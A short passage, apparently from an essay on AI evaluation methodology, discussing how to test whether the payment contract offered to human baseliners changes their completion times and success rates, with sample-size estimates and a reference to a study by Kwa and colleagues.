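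Comparing only the times of successful attempts could also give the wrong answer, because a contract that persuades slow people to finish instead of quitting may raise the average time. The evaluator should also compare the share of all assigned people who finish within eight hours. With one attempt per person, detecting a rise in that share from 50 to 65 percent takes about 167 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent takes about 385. Fixed-time tasks are simpler, because the evaluator can compare the scores of everyone assigned to each contract, using the last saved version from anyone who leaves early.

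An evaluator who is already paying for baselines could run the experiment at little extra cost by varying the bonus between attempts. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts, almost exactly the number in the lowest estimate. But half of the attempts would take place under the worse contract, and the evaluator would have to adjust those times or scores before combining them with the rest.
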